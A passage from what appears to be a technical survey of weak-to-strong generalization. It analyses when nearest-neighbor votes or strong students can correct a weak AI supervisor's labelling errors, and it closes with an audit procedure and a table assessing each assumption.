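Other learners have a similar problem. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match a teacher's outputs can benefit when the teacher smooths out noise in the original data, but the student also inherits the teacher's systematic errors. Xu, James and Ryu argue in *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) that any student able to represent the labeler's predictions approaches the labeler's accuracy as weak labels accumulate. They trained six image models with 8 to 89 million parameters on tissue slides, using labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text. When these labels dominated the training data, all six models had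 an area under the ROC curve between 0.841 and 0.865.

Xu and colleagues also replaced BiomedCLIP's labels with correct labels flipped at random to give the same error rate. This raised the area under the curve by 0.09 to 0.11 on the tissue slides and by 0.08 to 0.20 on images of skin lesions, but lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04 on chest X-rays with 15 possible labels. BiomedCLIP only distinguished normal from abnormal X-rays, and Xu and colleagues attribute the exception to this distinction being informative about many diseases at once.

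A vote can still improve on a fixed supervisor in two ways. The strong model's representation may merge inputs that the supervisor treats differently, or the neighborhood may be wider than the regions where the supervisor is wrong.

### Representations that merge inputs

Suppose the supervisor gives label 0 to every review containing "not bad", because of the word "bad". Suppose also that 30% of mildly positive reviews contain this phrase, and that all mildly positive reviews have true label 1. If the strong model's representation gives every mildly positive review the same vector, the neighbors of a new one are a random sample of these reviews, and about 30% of them have the wrong label. The flip rate is 0 or 1 for each text, but 0.3 at the shared vector. As long as the training reviews are independent draws, a majority vote of 51 neighbors is wrong only about once in 700 cases.

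This works with any amount of data, but only if the merging is exact. If the phrase moves the vector even slightly, then as the data grows, reviews with the phrase will eventually have enough close neighbors that also contain it, and the vote again reproduces the supervisor's labels. Real representations generally give different texts different vectors, so the result depends on how far apart those vectors are relative to the width of the neighborhood.

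Li and Cai derive an exact version of the merging argument for linear students and squared error. In their main case, the student learns the best approximation of the supervisor's labels that its representation can express. Let A be the student's error when trained on correct labels. Its error with the supervisor's labels is A plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express. The student therefore beats the supervisor when the part it can't express is larger than A. This is why supervisors with the same squared error of 5 led to student errors of 3 and 6 in the earlier example.

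We can't tell from the supervisor's labels alone whether the student will beat the supervisor. Li and Cai construct two tasks with the same inputs and supervisor outputs. Training on those outputs reduces the squared error by 3 in one task and increases it by 1 in the other. Even with unlimited unlabeled data, we couldn't tell which task we have, so we need some correct labels.

### Neighborhoods wider than the patches of error

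Now let 10,000 training points lie uniformly at random between 0 and 1, all with true label 1. The supervisor is wrong on one interval of length 0.002 in every stretch of length 0.01, so 20% of its labels are wrong. Each of these intervals contains about 20 training points.

With k = 10, the neighborhood is about 0.001 wide, half the width of a patch. Most of the votes for an item in a patch are wrong, and the overall error rate is about 19%. (It is slightly below 20% because ties go to 1.)

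With k = 400, the neighborhood is about 0.04 wide and covers the equivalent of four patches and the correct stretches between them. About 80 of the 400 votes are wrong. That number typically varies by only about 8, so the wrong votes almost never reach a majority.

The change happens at about k = 40, where a neighborhood centered on a patch contains the patch's 20 wrong labels and 20 correct ones from outside it. The vote repeats the patch's error when k is smaller and corrects it when k is larger, apart from random variation near the threshold.

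More data can therefore make the vote worse. The table uses k = √n, which meets the conditions of Stone's theorem.

| Training points n | Neighbors k | Width of the neighborhood | Wrong votes at the center of a patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 20% |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0.005 | 40% |
| 62,500 | 250 | 0.004 | 50% |
| 250,000 | 500 | 0.002 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100% |

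With 10,000 points the vote corrects almost every error, but with a million it copies almost all of them. Increasing k in proportion to n would avoid this by keeping the neighborhood's width fixed, but then the vote would no longer be consistent in general.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found something similar in linear regression. Their student has the same form as its supervisor and fits the supervisor's labels exactly. With fewer labels than coordinates, it can't reproduce the supervisor completely, and it may lose more of the supervisor's noise than of its signal. In their basic case, the student beats the supervisor only for an intermediate number of labels, because too few contain too little signal and too many pass on the noise. The limits of this range depend on the noise level and on how the inputs vary in different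 directions, and the range can split in two.

They also cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which more labels from the teacher, beyond some point, shrank the student's advantage toward zero, even when the student was much larger.

Patch size also matters for neural networks trained in the ordinary way. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which 20% of the training images had wrong labels. The network was almost 100% accurate on test images when the errors were scattered at random, but only about 80% accurate when they were concentrated. Drory and colleagues compare the concentrated errors to those of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat.

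To concentrate the errors, Drory and colleagues trained a network on correct labels and used its vectors to divide each class into clusters. They then gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. This test is severe because almost all of a mislabeled image's nearest neighbors have the same wrong label. A real supervisor's errors may form smaller clusters.

### The price of a wide neighborhood

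A wide neighborhood can also outvote a small group of correct labels, as it did with the reviews of the recalled product. Suppose the true label is 0 between 0.50 and 0.51 and 1 everywhere else, and the supervisor still gets 20% of the labels wrong in the same pattern. At the center of that interval, the 400 nearest points include 100 from inside it, of which 80 are labeled 0, and 300 from outside, of which about 60 are labeled 0 by mistake. Only about 140 of the 400 labels are 0, so the majority label is 1, which is wrong.

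A vote among the 100 nearest neighbors gives the correct answer there, because 80 of them are labeled 0. In this example, k has to be above about 40 to remove the patches of error and below about 200 to keep the exception. If the exception were smaller than the patches, no single k would do both.

Errors at a true border between classes are also hard to remove. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the true label changes from 0 to 1 at 0.500, but the supervisor puts the change at 0.502 and makes no other mistakes. Its labels are then identical to those of a perfect supervisor on a task whose border is at 0.502. A vote among the k nearest neighbors puts the border at about 0.502 for any k, because that is where half of the neighbors have each label.

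### How many votes correlated errors are worth

Wide neighborhoods help because they include labels whose errors have less to do with each other. Suppose each neighbor's label is wrong with probability p, and the errors of any two neighbors have correlation r. The variance of the share of wrong votes is

p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The extra term (k − 1)r comes from the covariances between pairs of errors. Since k independent errors would give a variance of p(1 − p)/k, the k correlated votes are worth

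k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. For k = 50 and r = 0.1, this is 50/5.9, or about 8.5. However many neighbors we add, the effective number of votes never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation r | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 500 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 83.5 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At an error rate of 0.3, nine independent votes fail about 10% of the time, compared with 0.14% for 51.

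Xu and colleagues use a milder discount for training on weak labels. They multiply each label's value by 1 − r, however many there are, so 50 votes would count as 45. This discount is too small for a vote, because the number of correlated pairs grows faster than the number of votes.

The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation. If the correlations differ, r is their average over all pairs in the neighborhood. In the interval example, the errors at two points have an average correlation of 0.375 if the points are 0.001 apart and −0.25 if they are 0.005 apart, averaging over where in the pattern the pair lies. A vote among 10 neighbors contains only close pairs, but a vote among 400 contains pairs at many distances, and their correlations largely cancel.

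### Varying flip rates and a randomly drawn supervisor

The same average correlation can arise in two situations. In the first, the flip rate varies over the input space. Suppose 15.5% of the labels are wrong in half of the regions and 44.5% in the other half, for an overall error rate of 30%, and errors are independent within each region. (For a deterministic supervisor, this could happen if the representation merges inputs.) If we pick a region at random, the errors of two neighbors in it have a correlation of 0.1, because they share the region's flip rate.

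Both flip rates here are below one half, so a large vote gives the right answer in every region. Within any one region the votes are uncorrelated, and extra votes keep helping. The formula suggests that a vote of any size is worth at most 10 independent votes because its correlation describes how the share of wrong votes differs between regions.

In the second situation, the supervisor is one random draw. For instance, finetuning the same small model again on different training examples would produce a supervisor with somewhat different errors. Suppose that at every input, 30% of the supervisors we could have drawn are wrong, but each supervisor is right or wrong on a whole neighborhood at once. Across all possible supervisors, the flip rate is 0.3 everywhere, just as it would be under harmless uniform noise. But all our labels come from one supervisor, so r = 1 and a vote among many neighbors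 is no more accurate than a single label. The vote is wrong in 30% of neighborhoods on average, however many examples that supervisor labels.

In this case, drawing several supervisors independently and taking the majority label would reduce the error rate to 16.3% with five supervisors and 5% with fifteen. This only works for errors that vary between supervisors. If most of the possible supervisors make the same mistake, the majority label is likely to be wrong too.

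### A guarantee for errors that are far apart

Bahri, Jiang and Gupta, in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, replace independence with a condition on distance. They start with n correctly recorded examples, whose true labels may be uncertain, and add a set C of examples with wrong labels in any arrangement. S₂(C) is the smallest distance between two examples in C. Their Theorem 1 requires, in D dimensions, that

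k ≤ K · S₂(C)^D · n

where K is a constant that depends on the data distribution. It also assumes that η is Hölder smooth and that the density is bounded away from zero. Another upper limit on k keeps η from changing too much within the neighborhood, and k must be at least of order log n. With high probability, the vote then matches the Bayes classifier at every point where η is at least a chosen distance from one half.

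This is because the k neighbors lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/D), which the condition keeps below a constant multiple of S₂(C). A ball of that size can hold only a bounded number of points that are all at least S₂(C) apart, so the number of wrong votes stays bounded as k grows, and their share goes to zero.

The same reasoning limits how many labels can be wrong. If all the mislabeled points are at least S₂(C) apart, there are at most about S₂(C)^(−D) of them, and the condition makes this at most of order n/k. The share of wrong labels is then at most of order 1/k, which is 1% when k = 100 and the constants are set to 1. Since k must grow with n, the permitted share goes to zero as n grows.

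A supervisor with a fixed error rate of 16% doesn't meet this condition on large datasets. The interval example doesn't either, although a vote among 400 neighbors corrects its errors. Even uniform noise doesn't meet it, because some randomly placed errors land very close together. The theorem covers any arrangement of a few isolated errors, but it doesn't cover most of the errors that a vote can correct in practice.

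Bahri and colleagues tested how the distance between mislabeled examples affects accuracy. They drew 100 correctly labeled examples from two normal distributions and placed 100 mislabeled ones on a square grid. A vote among the 10 nearest neighbors became more accurate as they widened the grid. But widening it also moves many of the mislabeled examples away from the correctly labeled ones, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of spacing. They leave open whether another measure would better describe how difficult an arrangement of errors is.

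### The expansion condition

Lang and colleagues don't require the errors to be far apart. They require the wrongly labeled inputs to have enough correctly labeled neighbors. Each input x has a neighborhood, which could contain its paraphrases or all inputs within a fixed distance in some representation. Within one true class, call the inputs that the supervisor labels correctly the good set and the others the bad set. For any group U of good inputs, let N(U) be all the inputs that are neighbors of at least one member of U. The condition, called (c, q)-expansion, requires that whenever U contains more than a fraction q of the good set,

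(share of the bad set in N(U)) > c × (share of the good set in U)

With c = 0.8, any half of the good set must have neighbors that make up more than 40% of the bad set. The theorem only requires this for groups that some possible student labels correctly and robustly. A student is robust at x if it gives every neighbor of x the same label it gives x.

If a student is right on the good inputs and robust there, it must also be right on their bad neighbors, and expansion guarantees that there are many of these. Let α be the supervisor's error rate on the class, which must be below one half. Let D now be the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and ν the share on which it isn't robust. The student's error on true labels is then at most

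D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αν/(1 − 2α)

This holds if q is below 3(1 − 2α)/4 and the inputs where the student disagrees with the supervisor or isn't robust make up at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the total. Without expansion, we would know only that the error is at most D + α.

The interval example meets the condition if each neighborhood extends 0.006 in both directions, with c as close to 1 as we like. A student that always answers 1 is robust everywhere and disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of inputs. The bound on its error is 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.5) = 0.1. The student's actual error is zero, so the bound is loose, but it guarantees an error rate at most half the supervisor's.

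A student that copied the supervisor exactly would have D = 0 and an error of 0.2. The theorem allows this only if the student fails to be robust on more than 35% of inputs. The theorem's neighborhoods keep a fixed size as the dataset grows, but a vote with k/n going to zero eventually gives different answers within them. The vote then stops being robust, and the bound no longer rules out that it copies the supervisor.

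Full robustness is a strong assumption for a neural network. Lang and colleagues also prove a version of the result for students that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbors. This version requires a stronger form of expansion, which doesn't depend on a few rare connections between inputs.

The experiment tested the theory on movie reviews, with the supervisor that labels a review by whether it contains "incredible" or "horrible". The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT vectors. A paraphrase model and GPT-4 generated the neighbors. The table covers reviews that the supervisor labeled, and the student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

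| True class | Measured c | Supervisor's error | Student's disagreement with supervisor | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly distinguishes the class where the student corrected the supervisor from the class where it didn't. (It comes from a tighter version of the theorem; the simpler formula above gives at least 9% for negative reviews.) But this is a single dataset with a very crude supervisor. Lang and colleagues could only use a heuristic to search for the worst group U, so the true values of c may be lower. Measuring c also requires true labels, so we can't run this check when we only have the supervisor's answers.

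### Later work on expansion

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) describes a kind of data in which expansion is plausible. Some inputs contain an easy pattern that the weak supervisor can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the strong model can use, and some contain both. In the reviews, the word "horrible" could be an easy pattern and a description of returning the product a hard one. When a review contains both, the supervisor labels it correctly because of the word. The strong model can learn from these reviews what the description means and apply that to reviews without the word.

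Their version of the theorem requires expansion between correctly labeled inputs with both patterns and wrongly labeled inputs with only the hard pattern. In a synthetic test, the strong model did poorly when few inputs contained both patterns, and approached the accuracy of training on true labels as the number of such inputs grew. The proportions also matter for a neighbor vote, because if most neighbors of a hard review also lack the easy word, the vote still relies on the supervisor's unreliable labels.

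Lang and colleagues also bound the student's error on inputs that the supervisor leaves unlabeled. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) applies this bound to filtering, where we keep only the labels that seem reliable. Stricter filtering can lower the supervisor's error rate on the remaining inputs, but it can also make those inputs less like the removed ones, and then the bound may no longer hold. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) calculated an upper bound of 0.32 on the student's error for cell nuclei in brain images. The observed error was 0.17, lower than the labels' error rate.

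Other assumptions lead to a more pessimistic result. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) treat the strong model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different ways of answering a question. The strong model has to learn the right mixture for a new task from a weak supervisor whose answers are biased. In this setting, training on the weak labels is inconsistent, and so is training on labels that the strong model has first rewritten. Somerstep and colleagues construct a consistent method that combines the weak labels with the strong model's original knowledge and separates out the hidden concepts, but they describe it as idealized and possibly impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

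## Which assumptions hold for a weak AI supervisor (2023 to 2026)

The theorems about neighbor votes make assumptions about the labeler and the data that may not hold when the labeler is an AI model. Burns and colleagues found that a strong model's accuracy varied widely depending on which of its training labels were wrong, even when the error rate was the same. For each dataset, they flipped correct labels to make several sets with exactly the weak model's error rate. In one set they flipped labels at random. In the others they flipped the labels of the longest inputs, the shortest inputs, the inputs that a strong model trained on correct labels was least sure about, or the inputs it was confidently right about.

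Li and Cai found a similar gap in simulations. The rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when supervisors' errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when the errors were structured.

These students were finetuned networks and linear models, so the results don't directly apply to a nearest-neighbor vote. The vote's guarantees depend on seven assumptions, some of which have much better evidence than others.

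### Right more than half the time in every region

For two-class tasks with certain answers, this is all that a large vote needs.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 305 multiple-choice questions from ten areas of law. Each question had four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Averaged over the models, accuracy was lowest in procedural and administrative law (71% each) and highest in labor law (81%). On these averages, the assumption appears to hold.

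The averages don't show that some of the less accurate models came close to guessing in the harder areas of law. Each area had only 20 to 53 questions, so the figure for one model in one area is imprecise. An area of law is also far broader than the neighborhood used in a nearest-neighbor vote, so a model could be right on 70% of administrative law questions and wrong on nearly every question about one statute.

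A weak supervisor can also be wrong on nearly every input in a task. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters that solved fewer than 5% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. In their theory, Shin and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that a weak supervisor is nearly always wrong on inputs with only a hard pattern.

When the answers are uncertain, a large vote can give the worse answer even if the labeler is right more than half the time. This happens on the mixed reviews, where the class-conditional review labeler is right about 82% of the time.

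Checking this assumption requires true labels from every region. The supervisor's own confidence is easier to obtain and can provide a hint. Shin and colleagues use it to find inputs that contain only a hard pattern. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues caution that such signals can be poorly calibrated on complex tasks, where a model may be confident and wrong.

### Equal error rates across classes

The image experiments of Islam and colleagues are fairly clear evidence against equal rates. On their degraded CIFAR-10 photos, strong pixel noise often led the four classifiers to label more images "frog", and blur often led them to label more images "cat". On handwritten digits, several kinds of damage shifted labels toward 8. Such a labeler frequently mistakes other classes for the favored one.

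Language models showed a similar bias on the law questions. They systematically missed questions whose correct option was "both" or "none of the above", choosing a concrete, plausible option instead. Two of the five questions that all 15 models got wrong were of this kind.

Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to label chest X-rays for 15 classes. It gave each X-ray a single score for looking abnormal, and they used that score for every class, including "No Finding". A student trained almost entirely on these labels had an area under the ROC curve of 0.284 for "No Finding", so it usually ranked an abnormal X-ray above a normal one. Presumably, the score tended to be lower for X-rays that belonged to this class than for those that didn't. If so, p0 + p1 is above 1, and both the plain vote and the corrected threshold fail.

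Unequal flip rates are the easiest of the labeler's faults to measure. If both rates are near 0.16 and experts check 200 examples of each true class, the estimated difference between the rates has a standard error of about 0.037. The corrected threshold depends on half that difference, so its standard error is about 0.018. But a single pair of rates is useful only if it applies throughout the data.

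### Error rates that don't depend on the example

This assumption fails by definition for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested whether sampling several answers makes the errors more random. They used 15 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and collected about 350 answers from each model to each of 529 Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity.

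Each model's error had two parts, its average error on the question and the variation between its answers to that question. For the median model, the average error accounted for 90.6% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7% for the median model and 5.4% at most. If the answers had been unbiased on every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. These were numerical estimates sampled at a fairly low temperature, so the percentages need not apply to classification. Still, they give little reason to expect coin-flip errors from a language model.

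Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict whether a teacher's label was correct, using the teacher's internal vector for the last token of its answer. It scored a randomly chosen correct label above a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time on general-knowledge questions, 91% on chess puzzles and 83% to 84% on mathematics. These results are consistent with the error rate varying between examples, but don't prove that it does. If the vector encoded the right answer, the network could detect even randomly flipped labels by comparing them with that answer.

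Islam and colleagues measured the variation between examples directly. For each photo, they averaged the four classifiers' probabilities, then computed the squared distance between this average and the mean for the photo's true class. This score would be zero if all photos in a class had the same label probabilities, but it was positive in all 45 of their CIFAR-10 settings.

A positive score was almost certain because any difference between two dogs produces one, so the size of the score is more informative. With light frost added to the photos, about 10% of the labels were wrong and the score was 0.070. A labeler that was always right on 90% of photos and always wrong on the rest would score between 0.18 and 0.19. The errors were therefore well short of deterministic, but the chance of error was far from the same for every photo.

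### The range assumption

The range assumption holds trivially for many AI labeling tasks. For example, each law question has exactly one correct option, so η for "is this answer correct?" is 0 or 1 everywhere and takes both values.

The method of extremes usually fails for a weak supervisor because it applies the flip rates of the easiest examples to all the rest. In the trust-function experiments, the general-knowledge teacher answered 52.6% of test questions correctly on average, while 98% of the labels that the trust function ranked highest were correct. An estimate based on such easy examples would put the error rate near 2%, although the overall rate is close to one half.

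A fixed supervisor also causes a problem if it labels every point in some neighborhoods 0 and every point in others 1. The share of 1s then reaches both 0 and 1, so the method estimates both flip rates as zero and makes no correction, however many labels are wrong.

### True labels that are smooth in the strong model's representation

The vote needs neighbors that share a true label, and strong models often already seem able to answer correctly. In the trust-function experiments, a 14-billion-parameter student answered 79.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly before any training. Its accuracy rose to 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% after training on the most trusted weak labels, and 87.0% after training on correct labels.

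But a strong model's representations can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones without placing examples with the same label close together. Suppose we turn a four-option question into four examples, each pairing the question with one option, and label the correct one 1 and the others 0. The four texts are almost identical. If the distance mostly reflects the topic, the three nearest neighbors of the correct option are the three wrong ones, and a vote among them returns 0 even if every label is correct. The correct option may still be easy to separate from the others along a direction that contributes little to the distance.

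This may be one reason why EleutherAI's neighbor votes in a middle layer of Llama 3 mostly did worse than finetuning. In the same project, finetuned students consistently beat their supervisors across 21 language datasets, so the strong model evidently contained useful information. The votes could also have failed because of clustered errors or unequal error rates, and accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

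The evidence from images is more favorable. Most of the CIFAR-10 photos that Zhu, Song and Liu examined had the same true label as both of their nearest neighbors, even when the network was trained on noisy labels. However, those noisy labels didn't come from a weak AI supervisor.

With trusted labels, we can count how often neighbors share a true label and compare that with how often random pairs do. Random pairs agree 50% of the time if half of the examples are 1s, but 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²) if only 10% are. An agreement rate of 85% between neighbors would be good evidence of smoothness in the first case but almost none in the second.

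### Enough data nearby

This is the only assumption we can check without any true labels. For a sample of new items, we can measure the distance to the k-th neighbor. We can also count the training examples within some radius and within twice that radius, and compare the two counts to get a rough estimate of the local dimension. The vote is least trustworthy for items whose neighbors are unusually far away.

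AI labelers make additional labels cheap, but this doesn't help if the inputs themselves are rare. In the chest X-ray collection, 0.2% of the 112,120 images show a hernia, which is about 220. A random training set of 5,000 would contain about 10. A vote among 100 neighbors could never return "hernia", even if every label were correct and all 10 hernia images were among the neighbors. A vote among 15 could, but so few neighbors would give little protection against wrong labels.

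Even if a dataset also passes the density check, the neighbors' vote can still be wrong when the neighborhoods are small enough to fit inside regions where a fixed supervisor mislabels points.

### Errors that neighbors don't share

Many recent measurements of correlated errors compare different models on the same question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

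| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models. But the baseline is easy to exceed, because two models with nothing in common would often choose the same wrong option if it were much more tempting than the others. The measure also doesn't apply to two-class problems, where two wrong answers are always the same. How often both models are wrong at once matters there instead.

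Manrique and colleagues found that models that failed on a law question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%. Voting is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, though it is much less accurate than a vote of 15 independent models would be.

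On the Fermi questions, the errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that used only one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Agreement between models is also an unreliable way to filter labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student only on labels that two weak teachers agreed on, it reached 77.2%, compared with 78.5% for randomly chosen labels. More generally, Li and Cai note that disagreement can be used to detect only differences between supervisors' errors, not errors they all share.

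None of this shows that neighboring examples share errors. Fifteen models could all mislabel the same 16% of examples, with those examples scattered among ones they label correctly. A vote among the models would then repeat every error, while a vote among neighbors using any one model's labels would correct nearly all of them. Alternatively, three models could each be wrong throughout their own region, with no overlap. A vote among the models would then be right everywhere, but a vote among neighbors using one model's labels would keep all of that model's errors.

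A few results do suggest that neighboring questions share errors. Two of the ten hardest law questions concerned the same document, Resolution 368 of 2014, which the prompt didn't include. Of the 15 models, none answered the first question correctly and only one answered the second. This one gap in knowledge caused errors on both questions. In the Fermi data, every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so questions with answers of similar size shared an error. This trend explained 17% of the question-level error for the median model.

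On the tissue slides of Xu and colleagues, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels did worse than students trained on randomly flipped labels with the same error rate. Performance also fell further as more of BiomedCLIP's labels were added. A student trained on 5,000 correct labels had an area under the ROC curve of 0.970, which dropped to 0.954 with 1,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels added, 0.937 with 5,000, and 0.874 with 50,000.

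Burns and colleagues saw the same contrast during training. A strong model trained on a weak model's labels often improved at first and then learned the weak model's errors, while one trained on labels with random errors often kept improving. A network can memorize any labels, but since the error rates were equal, the difference suggests that the weak model's errors followed patterns the strong model could learn from the inputs. Examples that fit such a pattern may well lie close together in the strong model's representation, but training curves don't show how close, or whether wrong labels outnumber right ones in that region.

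The trust functions show that wrong labels can be told apart from correct ones in the teacher's representation, but the vote uses the student's representation, where the same errors could be more scattered. To find out, we have to check the labels within neighborhoods of the student's representation.

### An audit with trusted labels

Such an audit could have four steps:

1. Choose the representation, distance and k that the vote will use. Draw new items at random from the data on which the vote will run.
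2. For each item, pick five of its k nearest training examples at random. (The five closest would overstate the problem, because very close examples are the most likely to share an error.)
3. Have experts label the five examples without seeing the weak labels.
4. Record which weak labels are wrong and estimate the quantities below.

The first quantities are the overall error rate p and the flip rate for each true class. These take no more than counting.

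The next is the correlation between the errors of two examples in the same neighborhood. If a fraction b of all such pairs are both wrong, the correlation is

r = (b − p²) / (p(1 − p))

With p = 0.3, independent errors would make both labels wrong in 9% of pairs. If both are wrong in 17% of the audited pairs, then r = 0.08/0.21 = 0.38. This is the same kind of quantity as the 0.906 that Fortuna and Bertalanič report, with neighborhoods in place of questions. The value of r determines how many independent votes the neighbors are equivalent to.

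The last is the share of neighborhoods where most labels are wrong, which a raw count can overstate. If the error rate is 30% everywhere, three or more of five labels are wrong in 16.3% of samples by chance, even though a large vote would be right in every neighborhood. The table shows what the audit would find for four labelers, each wrong on 30% of examples, assuming that each input has one certain answer.

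| Labeler | Correlation r | Samples with three or more of five wrong | Samples with four or five wrong | Neighborhoods where most labels are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% wrong everywhere | 0 | 16.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 15% wrong in half of them, 45% in the rest | 0.11 | 21.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 10% wrong in two thirds of them, 70% in the rest | 0.38 | 28.5% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| Always wrong in 30% of them, never in the rest | 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

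The second labeler produces wrong majorities more often than the chance level of 16.3%, but a large vote would still correct all of its errors. So an excess of wrong majorities shows that the error rate varies, but it doesn't show that the rate exceeds one half anywhere.

An audit of 200 neighborhoods would use 1,000 expert labels. The first labeler would produce about 33 wrong majorities, though any count from 22 to 43 would be unremarkable. The second would produce about 43, so the two might be indistinguishable by this count. The correlation is more sensitive, because for independent errors its estimate would fall within about 0.045 of zero in most audits, well below the second labeler's 0.11. The third labeler would be easy to identify on every measure.

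To find out whether a suspicious neighborhood has a wrong majority, the experts have to label more points from it. If the neighborhood's error rate is 30%, a sample of 25 new points will have a wrong majority only 1.7% of the time. If the error rate is 70%, the sample will have one 98.3% of the time. At 45%, the sample will still have a wrong majority 31% of the time, so borderline neighborhoods need hundreds of labels. The five original labels shouldn't count toward this test, because we chose the neighborhood for having many errors among them.

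The same expert labels show how often neighbors share a true label. If neighbors often differ, counting the weak labels' errors isn't enough, as the mixed reviews showed. We then have to compare the majority weak label in each neighborhood with the majority expert label, and five expert labels per neighborhood are too few for that.

A random audit can miss small regions altogether, a problem Li and Cai analyze for trusted labels drawn at random. A random sample of 200 items has a 13% chance of including none from a region with 1% of the data. The chance is 67% for a region with 0.2%, which is the share of hernias among the X-rays. Sampling more heavily where the supervisor is unsure or neighbors are far away would help, as long as we reweight the results to match the true proportions.

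Expert labels contain mistakes too. If the experts mislabel 5% of examples, independently of the supervisor's errors, a supervisor that is wrong on 10% of examples appears to be wrong on 14% (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05). Audit results also apply only to the exact supervisor audited. When Xu and colleagues tried four different prompts for BiomedCLIP on skin images, up to 88% of its labels changed.

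An audit of this size may use more correct labels than it saves. On the tissue slides, a student trained on 100 correct labels scored 0.868, and adding BiomedCLIP's labels lowered its score. With 1,000 correct labels, as many as the audit uses, it scored 0.936. Training on correct labels alone began to do better than adding BiomedCLIP's at 20 to 50 correct labels for the skin images and 250 to 500 for the chest X-rays. An audit makes more sense if the task is hard to learn from 1,000 examples, or if the audit's results will apply to many later uses of the same supervisor.

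Xu and colleagues propose a much less demanding rule for someone who only wants to know whether to use the weak labels. It needs 10 to 50 correct labels for validation. The user trains one student on the available correct labels alone, and adds the weak labels only if this student scores below the weak labeler on the validation set. The rule correctly predicted whether the weak labels would help in 39 of 42 comparisons, including all 30 in which the difference was statistically significant. It doesn't identify which assumption failed or where.

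The larger difficulty is that the audit requires someone who can recognize the right answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues partly avoid this by training their trust functions on a dataset with known answers and applying them to a different one, such as a harder mathematics collection. This worked when both datasets had the same format, but much less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. An audit on easier data has a similar weakness, because those data may lack the neighborhoods where the supervisor is mostly wrong.

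The table sets out how each assumption fares for weak AI supervisors.

| Assumption | Evidence | Can we check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right more than half the time in every region | Holds on average in broad areas of law; fails on some hard tasks; little is known about small neighborhoods | Only with trusted labels in each region |
| Equal error rates across classes | Usually doubtful: favored classes in degraded photos, missed "none of the above" answers | Yes, with a few hundred trusted labels |
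| Error rates independent of the example | Fails for a fixed model; repeated sampling barely helped on Fermi questions | Yes, with trusted labels; repeated sampling alone shows only how consistent the model is |
| Range assumption | Holds if every answer is certain and both classes occur, but rates from easy examples don't carry over to hard ones | Not from the noisy labels |
| True labels smooth in the strong model's representation | Good for some image data; mixed for language, where neighbor votes mostly did worse than finetuning | Yes, by comparing trusted labels of neighbors with those of random pairs |
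| Enough data nearby | Depends on the dataset; fails for rare classes | Yes, without any true labels |
| Errors not shared by neighbors | Doubtful: students learn weak models' errors more readily than random ones; agreement between models is not evidence either way | Yes, with several trusted labels per neighborhood |
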